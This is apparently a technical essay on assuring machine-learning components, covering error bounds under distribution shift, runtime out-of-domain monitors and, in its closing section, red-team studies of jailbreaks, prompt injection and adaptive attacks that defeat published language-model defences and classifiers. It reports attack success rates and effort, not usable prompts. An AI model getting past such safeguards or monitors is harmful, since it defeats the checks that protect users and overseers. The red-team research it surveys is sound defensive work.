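Suppose 99.9% of the inputs in service follow the test distribution and the other 0.1% come from some unknown source. The distance is then at most 0.001. If the test error is one in a million, the error in service is at most

$$0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001,$$

or about one in a thousand. The unknown 0.1% has made the guarantee a thousand times weaker, and nearly all of the bound now comes from inputs that nobody tested. A further billion clean tests from $P$ would barely change it.

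The real error rate may be much lower than the bound, because the component may handle most of the unknown inputs correctly. The rate reaches the bound only if the component fails on all of them, which is unlikely when the inputs come from unusual weather but quite possible when someone chooses them because they cause failures.

For shifts between known conditions, the bound is often far too pessimistic. The share of fog is 1% at airport A and 20% at airport B, so the total variation distance between them is 0.19 if nothing else differs. For a detector tested at A and used at B, the bound on the error rate is about 19%, while the actual rate at B is 0.2%. The bound is this loose because the total variation distance doesn't account for the detector's known error rate in fog, which is 1 in 100.

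### Weighting regions by the operational profile

A developer who knows the profile can weight each region's result by its real share of the traffic, as with the evenly split test images. To support a claim about the overall rate, the developer weights an upper bound on each region's error rate instead of the measured rate.

Suppose an improved detector passes 5,000 clear approaches and 500 foggy ones without an error. To be 95% confident that both bounds hold, the developer computes each at 97.5% confidence, which replaces $3/n$ with about $3.7/n$.

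| | Clear | Fog | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the error rate | 0.074% | 0.74% | |
| Shares and result at airport A | 99% | 1% | 0.080% |
| Shares and result at airport B | 80% | 20% | 0.207% |

The same 5,500 tests support the limit of 0.1% at A but not at B. Another 2,000 approaches in fog without a failure would bring the total for B down to 0.089%. The claim for A holds as long as fog affects less than about 4% of approaches there, which an operator can check.

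This partly answers a doubt that Littlewood and Strigini raised in 1993. They wrote that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to characterise the difference. Weighting works when the regions capture that difference. If the fog at B were thicker than in the tests, they would not.

A developer who does not trust the shares can require every region to meet the limit, so that the shares no longer matter. But showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of the 76,416 combinations that remained in the VerticalCAS coverage count, with 95% confidence overall, would take about 1.1 billion tests. A profile lets the developer run far fewer tests on combinations that rarely occur.

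### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works like the threshold for the kernel-based domain boundary, but it attaches a margin to each output and limits how often the correct answer falls outside that margin. A developer could take 999 approaches with surveyed runway positions, measure the detector's position error in each, and sort the errors by size. If the 990th smallest is 14 metres, the system reports its runway position with a 14-metre radius. On a new approach, the true position has at least a 99% chance of lying within that radius.

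This holds for any detector, though a poor one gets a radius too large to be useful. It assumes only that the new approach is exchangeable with the 999 earlier ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 approaches was equally likely. The distance for the new approach is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it exceeds the 990th smallest of the earlier distances at most 1% of the time.

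As with the domain boundary, the 1% of misses at airport A could be exactly the foggy approaches. Guaranteeing a small error rate also requires many records, as in ordinary testing. A guarantee of at most one miss in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration approaches, because with fewer the radius would be infinite. If the distribution shifts, the guarantee weakens by up to the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, so a 0.1% unknown share could again raise the limit from one miss per million to 1,001.

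### What an assessor can check

| Number | What has to be true | What an assessor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| $3/n$ after clean tests | Independent draws from the profile, and a model fixed beforehand | How many separate flights, days and airports supplied the images, and how many versions used the test set |
| Training error plus $\varepsilon$ | Independent training data from the profile | Whether the bound is small enough to matter, and whether test results agree with it |
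| Test error plus total variation | A known limit on the unknown share | A random sample of inputs recorded in service |
| Weighted sum over regions | Known shares, and typical tests within each region | Weather and traffic records, season by season |
| Conformal radius | Exchangeable calibration and service data | How often the true position has fallen outside the radius in recent use |

These checks are better at refuting an assumption than at confirming it. Cima and colleagues explain why for images, which have too many dimensions to compare directly. An assessor has to reduce each image to a few quantities, such as brightness, contrast and altitude, and compare their distributions. If those differ between the test data and service, the image distributions must differ too, but if they match, the images may still differ in something the assessor did not measure. Similarly, a difference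 in fog shares proves that the total variation distance is at least that large, but no comparison of a few quantities can prove that the distance is small.

Examining the trained model can reveal problems that the comparison missed. Daedalean's aircraft detector once labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included helicopters whose rotors rest on a part with a similar triangular shape, so the network had apparently learned to associate that shape with helicopters. A histogram of brightness or altitude would not have revealed this problem.

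The unknown share is the hardest quantity to limit. An assessor who reviews 3,000 randomly chosen inputs from service and finds nothing unfamiliar can conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million reviews. Both figures hold only if the reviewer can recognise an unfamiliar input. A reviewer would mistake novelty data, such as records of take-offs on an unusually hot day that omit the temperature, for ordinary inputs.

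## Detecting inputs outside the domain at run time

A failure rate estimated from tests applies only to inputs like those tested, so engineers also try to detect other inputs during operation. They add a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, internal states or outputs and triggers a fallback when a check fails. A monitor on the runway detector checks, for each image from the aircraft's camera, whether the landing system may use the detector's output.

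The choice of fallback matters as much as the decision to reject. The system could mask the answer, withholding it and relying briefly on earlier ones. It could also switch to a conventional function, such as satellite navigation with a surveyed runway position, or hand over to the pilot. Masking works for a single bad image but not for a whole approach in fog, and handing over 100 feet above the ground is itself risky. Rejection can also be the less cautious choice, because a car with automatic emergency braking won't brake for a pedestrian if it discards the detection.

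### Declared parameters and raw inputs

The simplest monitors compare measured values with the ranges in the ODD. For the runway detector, satellite navigation and inertial sensors can supply the aircraft's position and attitude, and a few lines of ordinary code can check both. Reviewers can verify this code in the usual way. But such checks cover only parameters that are declared in the ODD and that a sensor can measure. For example, a monitor can't enforce a visibility limit of 600 metres on an aircraft that has no instrument for measuring visibility.

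Other monitors examine the image itself or the network's response to it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* proposes three categories of monitor. ODD monitors check declared conditions. OOD monitors compare the input with the training data, without using the network. Out-of-model-scope monitors check the network's internal values or output for signs of failure. Most researchers use "OOD detection" more loosely, for any method of detecting unfamiliar inputs, and many of those methods use the network's internal values.

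### How detectors score an input

Nearly all detectors compute a score $S(x)$ for how unusual an input $x$ is, and reject the input if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. They differ in how they compute the score.

**Confidence.** A classifier with $K$ categories produces one number $z_k$, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function converts these to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

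The oldest common method rejects an input if the largest $p_k$ is too low. The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Suppose a network classifies images of vehicles as trucks or cars. One image produces logits of 8 for "truck" and 2 for "car", and another produces 3 and −3. Softmax gives both images a probability of 99.8% for "truck", because it depends only on the difference between the logits. Their energy scores are about −8 and −3. If training images usually produce large logits, the energy score, unlike the softmax score, can flag the second image as unusual.

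**Distance.** The layer before the logits describes each image by a vector of features, $e(x)$. The Mahalanobis score measures how far this vector is from the nearest category's average $\mu_c$:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the training features normally vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 10 adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance to the $k$th closest training example. It requires no assumption about the shape of each category, but the monitor has to store and search the training features.

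**Reconstruction.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image $x$ to a few numbers and then rebuilds it as $\hat x$. Developers train it on ordinary images, hoping it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared error over the $d$ pixel values, $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2/d$.

**Likelihood.** A generative model estimates the probability density $p(x)$ of the training images, and the monitor uses $-\ln p(x)$ as the score.

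### Two measures, one with two meanings

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input from outside the domain scores higher than a randomly chosen input from inside it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a working monitor would raise, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95), which they define in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, treats outside inputs as positives. Its FPR@95 is the share of inside inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outside ones, so a high value indicates an availability problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection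 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the share of outside inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the inside ones, which is a safety problem.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for inputs inside and outside the domain follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 95% that catches 95% of outside inputs also rejects about 25% of inside ones. Rejecting only 5% of inside inputs at the same catch rate would take an AUROC of 99%.

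### Results on near and far shifts

Zhang and colleagues separate "near" images from outside the domain, which resemble the training images, from "far" ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the near images show other kinds of objects and the far ones include handwritten digits and textures. These are the AUROCs of some common methods, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

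| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (simplifies the network's internal values before scoring) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method wins everywhere. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't pick a detector from its score on somebody else's images. Under the same bell-curve assumption, ASH's result on near ImageNet images would mean rejecting about 70% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the outside ones. (On ImageNet, the benchmark's designers assigned image sets to "near" or "far" partly by how hard detectors found them, so the gap between the two is to some extent built in.)

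All these figures are for inputs that contain new kinds of object, a change researchers call a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the objects stay the same but the images look different, for instance through blur or fog. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and resampled ImageNet pictures to the images a detector should accept, most methods lost more than 10 points on the near test. The result for the softmax score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector in use would therefore tend to reject familiar objects in unfamiliar lighting, including many that the network could still classify.

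### Most alarms are false when outside inputs are rare

Suppose 1% of a component's inputs are outside its domain, and a monitor rejects 95% of those and 5% of the rest.

| Per 10,000 inputs | Outside | Inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Accepted | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. A pilot who gets about five false alarms for every real one may well start ignoring them all. If only 0.1% of inputs are outside the domain, fewer than 2% of the alarms are right.

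Such a monitor would still help the safety case. The share of accepted inputs that come from outside the domain would fall from 1% to about 0.05%, and that share made up most of the bound on the error rate in service. But this benefit depends on the 95% detection rate, which is much harder to establish than the 5% false-alarm rate.

At 10 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false alarm every two seconds. As with the detector's own errors, requiring several alarms in a row filters out scattered false alarms but not persistent ones. Snow around the runway, for example, would make every image of an approach unusual, even if the detector still found the runway. Similarly, if the monitor misses a condition outside the domain in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. Developers therefore have to count approaches rather than images when they estimate the rate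 of false alarms or misses.

### SMIRK's autoencoder

A monitor's drawbacks are easiest to see in a complete system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, the experimental pedestrian-braking system, which runs only in a simulator. When the radar reports an object on a collision course, a neural network searches the camera image for pedestrians and draws a box around any it finds. An autoencoder then reconstructs the contents of the box from 1,024 numbers. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK discards the detection and does not brake. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for things that are not people, which in the simulator are cones, pyramids and other simple shapes.

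The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but an odd object changed the error too little because most of the image was background. Using only the contents of the box, stretched to a standard shape, worked better, but the autoencoder still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range. SMIRK therefore uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away.

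Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on separate verification data. These are the results for the 158,066 images within 80 metres.

| | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

SMIRK's requirements allow false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres and up to 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres. The network alone failed because it produced false detections in 0.21% of images. With the autoencoder added as a monitor, the component met every requirement. The false detection rate fell to 0.015%, but the rate of missed pedestrians rose from 0.18% to 3.2%.

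The autoencoder discarded nine correct detections for each false one it removed. The 2,762 additional people missed were all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were men. The gain is also smaller than it looks, because about half of the 330 false detections were children whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and a vehicle should still brake for them.

Earlier tests showed little sign of this. The autoencoder had added only 20 misses within 80 metres on the internal test data. It discarded a share of correct detections about 90 times higher on the verification data, although both sets came from the same simulator.

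SMIRK also permanently ignores any object it has rejected once, a rule Borg and colleagues call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the autoencoder rejected correct detections at random, at the 1.8% rate suggested by verification, a pedestrian in view for 20 images would have about a 30% chance of being permanently ignored. The rejections are probably clustered, so the real chance should be lower. In simulated driving tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It still hit two pedestrians, who had started 20 metres away or less.

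### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* combines three monitors on one network that detects runways in synthetic images from LARD, an open data set built around a landing cone. The ODD monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the cone. The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects images with values that were extreme in training. The out-of-model-scope monitor records the network's internal values for correct detections in training, encloses them in boxes, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

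The test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. An answer counted as wrong if the network's box did not closely match the true one, and about 20% were wrong. The first three columns of the table give shares of all images, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong | Error rate among accepted answers |
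|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The paper concludes that the monitors complement one another, but the out-of-model-scope monitor alone achieved most of the improvement, with about a quarter as many rejections. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, so the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at finding wrong answers.

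The OOD monitor did much better on deliberately degraded images. In the thickest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the monitor rejected 96% of those. But it also rejected 94% of the images that the network got right, so it was detecting the fog rather than the network's errors. Under the heaviest random noise, where the network did worst, 82% of its answers were wrong, and the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected only about 6% of them.

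The paper accepts that such monitors reject too many good answers for use in a safety-critical system.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

In the runway test, looking unusual and causing an error were nearly unrelated. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had argued that researchers should therefore stop treating unfamiliarity as the target. For a model $f$ and a correct answer $\Omega(x)$, they define the model's scope as the inputs it gets right:

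$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

A perfect monitor would accept exactly the inputs in this set. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still reject unfamiliar images that the model handles correctly and accept familiar ones that the model gets wrong.

They also argue that nobody can say precisely where unfamiliarity begins. In one example, a network classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the experimenters brighten the images in steps. If the first step counts as out-of-distribution, a perfect detector discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. If it doesn't count, the detector accepts all the images from that step, and the network misclassifies nearly 20% of them. A developer with labelled images can avoid the question by measuring how many wrong answers each monitor rejects. *Can we Defend Against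 the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitors' thresholds, evaluates monitors this way.

Unfamiliarity still matters to a safety case, although the argument is right about how to evaluate a monitor. If the runway detector is used at a kind of airfield that nobody tested, it may work perfectly, but its developer has no measured error rate for such airfields, and the bounds from earlier tests do not apply. Rejecting images of those airfields keeps the component within the conditions for which there is evidence. A monitor tuned to known errors can't be relied on to reject unfamiliar inputs, as the heavy-noise case showed.

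*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the model's internal description of the scene. EASA's guidance on monitoring calls this the "situation representation" and distinguishes it from the input and the output, which the paper finds are the only two that established methods cover. The proposed monitor would discard a runway position unless the internal representation contained the features on which the model has been shown to rely. This could catch a confident answer produced without those features. It would probably not have caught the traffic cone that Daedalean's network labelled as a helicopter, because the network had apparently detected the shape it relied on, but in the wrong object.

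### A classifier has no reason to learn what is foreign

Li and colleagues object to using the features a classifier learns to detect inputs outside its domain. A network trained to distinguish trucks from cars learns whatever features separate the two. A dog may share some of those features with trucks, and the network then labels it a truck with high confidence, because training did not reward it for representing how dogs differ from both.

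One test used a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to detect dogs as outside the domain. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing, because the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. Confidence scores can also mislead, because the label can be uncertain even when the input is inside the domain. A photograph of a cup on a table, for example, may get a low confidence score because either label fits, even if such photographs were common in training.

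They also estimated how much of the problem a better score could solve. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both inside and outside images, which gives it information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard set of near images.

One remedy is to add a category for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. This worked when later inputs from outside the domain resembled those examples. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in the extra category recognised bottles and cans as outside its domain, but not hamsters and mice. A related method, which trains the network to be uncertain about examples from outside the domain, cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images.

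Li and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call the whole approach fundamentally flawed. Scores of 90% or more on far images show that the features often contain useful information, and they accept that larger and more varied training sets help. Still, their result is a strong reason to doubt that a cleverer formula will remove the remaining errors. The result matters less for a system like SMIRK, whose simulator contains only a handful of foreign objects, than for a car on a public road.

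### Why likelihood does not settle the matter

Generative models can fail to detect images from outside the domain, even though they seem to avoid this objection because they learn what ordinary images look like rather than how to classify them. Several research groups found that these models can assign a higher likelihood to such images than to the images they were trained on.

Part of the reason is that the most probable image need not be a typical one. Suppose a model treats 10,000 pixel values as independent draws from bell curves centred on mid-grey. The image with the highest density is then a uniform grey rectangle. Images drawn from the model almost never look like that, because nearly all of them contain about the same amount of noise and the rectangle contains none. If the camera failed and sent a blank grey frame, a monitor that rejects images with low likelihood would accept it.

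Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which values inside the domain follow a bell curve around 0, and values outside it follow one of the same width around 2. A model that fits the inside values exactly gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it also assigns high outlier scores to low values, such as −2. A model centred far below 0 fits the data badly but reaches 92%, because its outlier score rises with the value across the whole range. The best outlier score depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{outside})/p(x \mid \text{inside})$, and ordinary training data provide no information about the numerator.

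### What can be learned from inside examples alone

The missing numerator also limits what any algorithm can achieve. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems. Roughly, a problem is learnable in this theory if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible rule under every permitted distribution.

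An algorithm trained only on inputs from inside the domain cannot always find the best rule for rejecting outside inputs, however much data it has. For example, suppose inside inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all inputs in service come from outside. If the outside inputs are spread evenly between 8 and 12, the best rule rejects everything above 8, since outside inputs are more common there than inside ones. If they are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the best rule rejects everything below 2. The algorithm gets the same training data in both cases, so it produces the same rule and must do worse than the best rule in at least one of them.

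If the outside inputs never overlap with the inside ones, this example is no longer difficult, because rejecting everything below 0 and above 10 is always right. Fang also finds that some conditions of the theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples suffices for every permitted case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. This is of limited use in a safety case, because a developer who doesn't know which permitted case applies may not know whether the data are sufficient.

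### Who assures the monitor?

A developer can set the threshold using only ordinary data, by choosing what share of it to reject, as with the kernel-based domain boundary. The resulting false-alarm rate holds only if inputs in service resemble those data. In the runway experiment, rejecting the lowest and highest 1% of values for each of the four image properties would exclude at most 8% of images like those in training, but the OOD monitor rejected 19% of the test images. Some test images lay outside the landing cone, but the training set also covered only 22 runways, so its thousands of images provided limited evidence about how runways vary.

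The detection rate is harder to measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that developers can measure a learned detector's false alarms and compare detectors on chosen data sets, but cannot obtain an absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain. Developers therefore cannot establish the 95% in the base-rate example for outside inputs in general. When a situation is new in a way that leaves no trace in the input, the detection rate is no better than chance.

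Checks on declared parameters allow a modest number. The paper supposes that a component is meant for use in Germany, that being abroad accounts for half of all out-of-scope use, and that a location check detects 99% of those cases. The argument can then claim a detection rate of

$$0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495,$$

and has to count all other out-of-scope use as undetected. If 1% of use is out of scope, about 0.5% remains. The "half" is itself an estimate from data and expert opinion, but an assessor can at least examine it.

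If the safety case relies on a learned monitor to prevent a catastrophic error, EASA's initial refusal to accept learned components at levels A and B would presumably apply to the monitor too. If the monitor uses the same features as the main network, the two also share a cause of failure. Where available, a conventional check that uses separate information, such as a comparison with the surveyed runway position, avoids both problems.

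Any measured detection rate also holds only if nobody is choosing inputs to get past the monitor. Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing detectors, and that adding a detector gives an attacker one more component to target.

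## Users who search for inputs that fail

An attacker trying to get past a monitor can look at an output and use it to choose the next input. Bad weather does not adapt in this way, since fog does not thicken in response to a runway detector working in thin fog. The probability of failure therefore has to be calculated differently for attackers than for weather.

### Where the failure-rate argument breaks

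Random tests give an upper bound on $P(A)$, the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution $P$ is in the set $A$ of failing inputs. The developer then applies this bound to inputs in service, assuming that they also come from $P$.

A user who searches for failures does not affect the tests, so the limit on $P(A)$ still holds. The step from tests to service is the one that breaks. After $t$ attempts, the user's next input is

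$$x_{t+1} = g\bigl(x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_t, f(x_t)\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the component's output and $g$ is whatever method the user follows. The inputs now depend on $f$, and therefore on where its errors are. They can end up almost entirely inside $A$, however small $P(A)$ is. The total-variation bound remains true but becomes useless, because the distance between $P$ and such a distribution is close to 1.

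Suppose 1 in 10 million inputs in ordinary use causes a failure. A million random tests would find no failures about 90% of the time, and the developer would then report an upper bound of 3 failures per million inputs. That bound is correct, since the true rate is thirty times lower. But suppose a user who searches for failures has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-0.0001)^n$.

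| Attempts | Random inputs, 1 in 10 million | Search, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |

The rule of three works for the attacker too, because three times 10,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each output is more likely to succeed than the table shows, and one who keeps retrying the same bad idea is less likely to. Attackers also vary in skill. If 1 attacker in 100 succeeds on 1% of attempts and the others never succeed, the average success rate per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but a randomly chosen attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at all. A developer who tests with a few dozen people could easily miss the skilled attackers.

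An attacker may also need only one success, and other people can copy the input that worked. If 1 request in 100,000 uses a copied input that works, the overall failure rate is still only about 1 in 100,000, but nearly all of the failures go to people who wanted them.

### Errors that lie close to ordinary inputs

Geometry may be one reason that search beats chance by so much. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied such examples on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a neural network has to identify which.

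A network trained on 50 million points made no errors when tested on 20 million more. An automated search then found errors on the spheres themselves. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

To see how rare errors can be so close, consider a cap, the part of the inner sphere beyond some height $h$ above the equator. Gilmer and colleagues use an older theorem that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap is the one farthest from the other points on average. In $n$ dimensions, the height of a random point is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator. If the errors make up a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest one is therefore at most about

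$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error share of 1 in 10 million and 500 dimensions, this is $5.2/22.4$, or about 0.23. On an ordinary three-dimensional globe of radius 1, a patch of the same share would be a dot about 1.3 away on average.

The inputs that fail in this experiment are also ordinary. The search kept every candidate on the sphere, where all points are equally likely, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs would not catch them.

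The bound applies to any model that makes some errors on this data, but not to a perfect one. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose form suited the problem, on unlimited data, and it separated the spheres perfectly. When they trained the same kind of network on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution needs. In spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the original type of network, though there may have been some.

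Researchers dispute how far the result extends to real data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar theorem for more general data on a sphere, if each class takes up enough space. Its bound also depends on how concentrated the data are, and weakens if they occupy only a small region. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for two concentric spheres that misclassifies only a vanishingly small share of their points.

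Gilmer and colleagues raise the strongest doubt themselves. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from a typical image. A network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits did not force the errors to be that close, so something about the network or its training must have contributed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, therefore treats the spheres as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

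The theorem fits text even less well, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences. The evidence that search finds failures in language models comes from experiments.

### What happens when people attack language models

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to produce what its developer tried to block. A universal jailbreak works across most or all of a set of forbidden questions. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the model will read, such as an email, to redirect the model.

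Developers often test defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, which is like testing the runway detector only on last year's weather. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the attacks, although the original papers for the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

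Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation it would take to make it fail. Their results refute the original claims about the defences but do not show that the defences are worthless. Nasr and colleagues accept that a filter that stops casual attackers may still be worth having.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several tests of a defence called "constitutional classifiers", including estimates of the attackers' effort. The classifiers are separate models that check prompts and answers for dangerous material, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the first test, 183 people tried to find a universal jailbreak and failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. But that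 prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A more practical version was then open to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

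If successes had arrived at a constant rate, the chance that all four would fall in those two days would have been $(2/7)^4$, or 0.7%. The participants were presumably learning as they worked through the questions in order, and a cash prize announced on the third day may have drawn in more effort. Whatever the cause, five days without a success were poor evidence about the sixth day. The test was also easier than a real attack in two respects: participants got feedback on their progress from an automatic grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

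In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the defence, again paying people to attack them. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
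|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours. The falling rate in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. At the earliest version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would still be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. (All the authors worked at Anthropic.)

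A rate per query is also a strange measure for a search. Somebody took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability in the production version, and that time is a better measure of the protection than the 198,000 queries. One group's failure to find a jailbreak also doesn't show that another group will fail. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries to the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

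Outside testers report a similar mix of progress and failure. The UK AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. Safeguards were much weaker in other models and for other kinds of request, and more capable models were hardly more robust. In 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reported that the institute's team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

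FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak in dollars. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,500 attacks, assembled from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI infers that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

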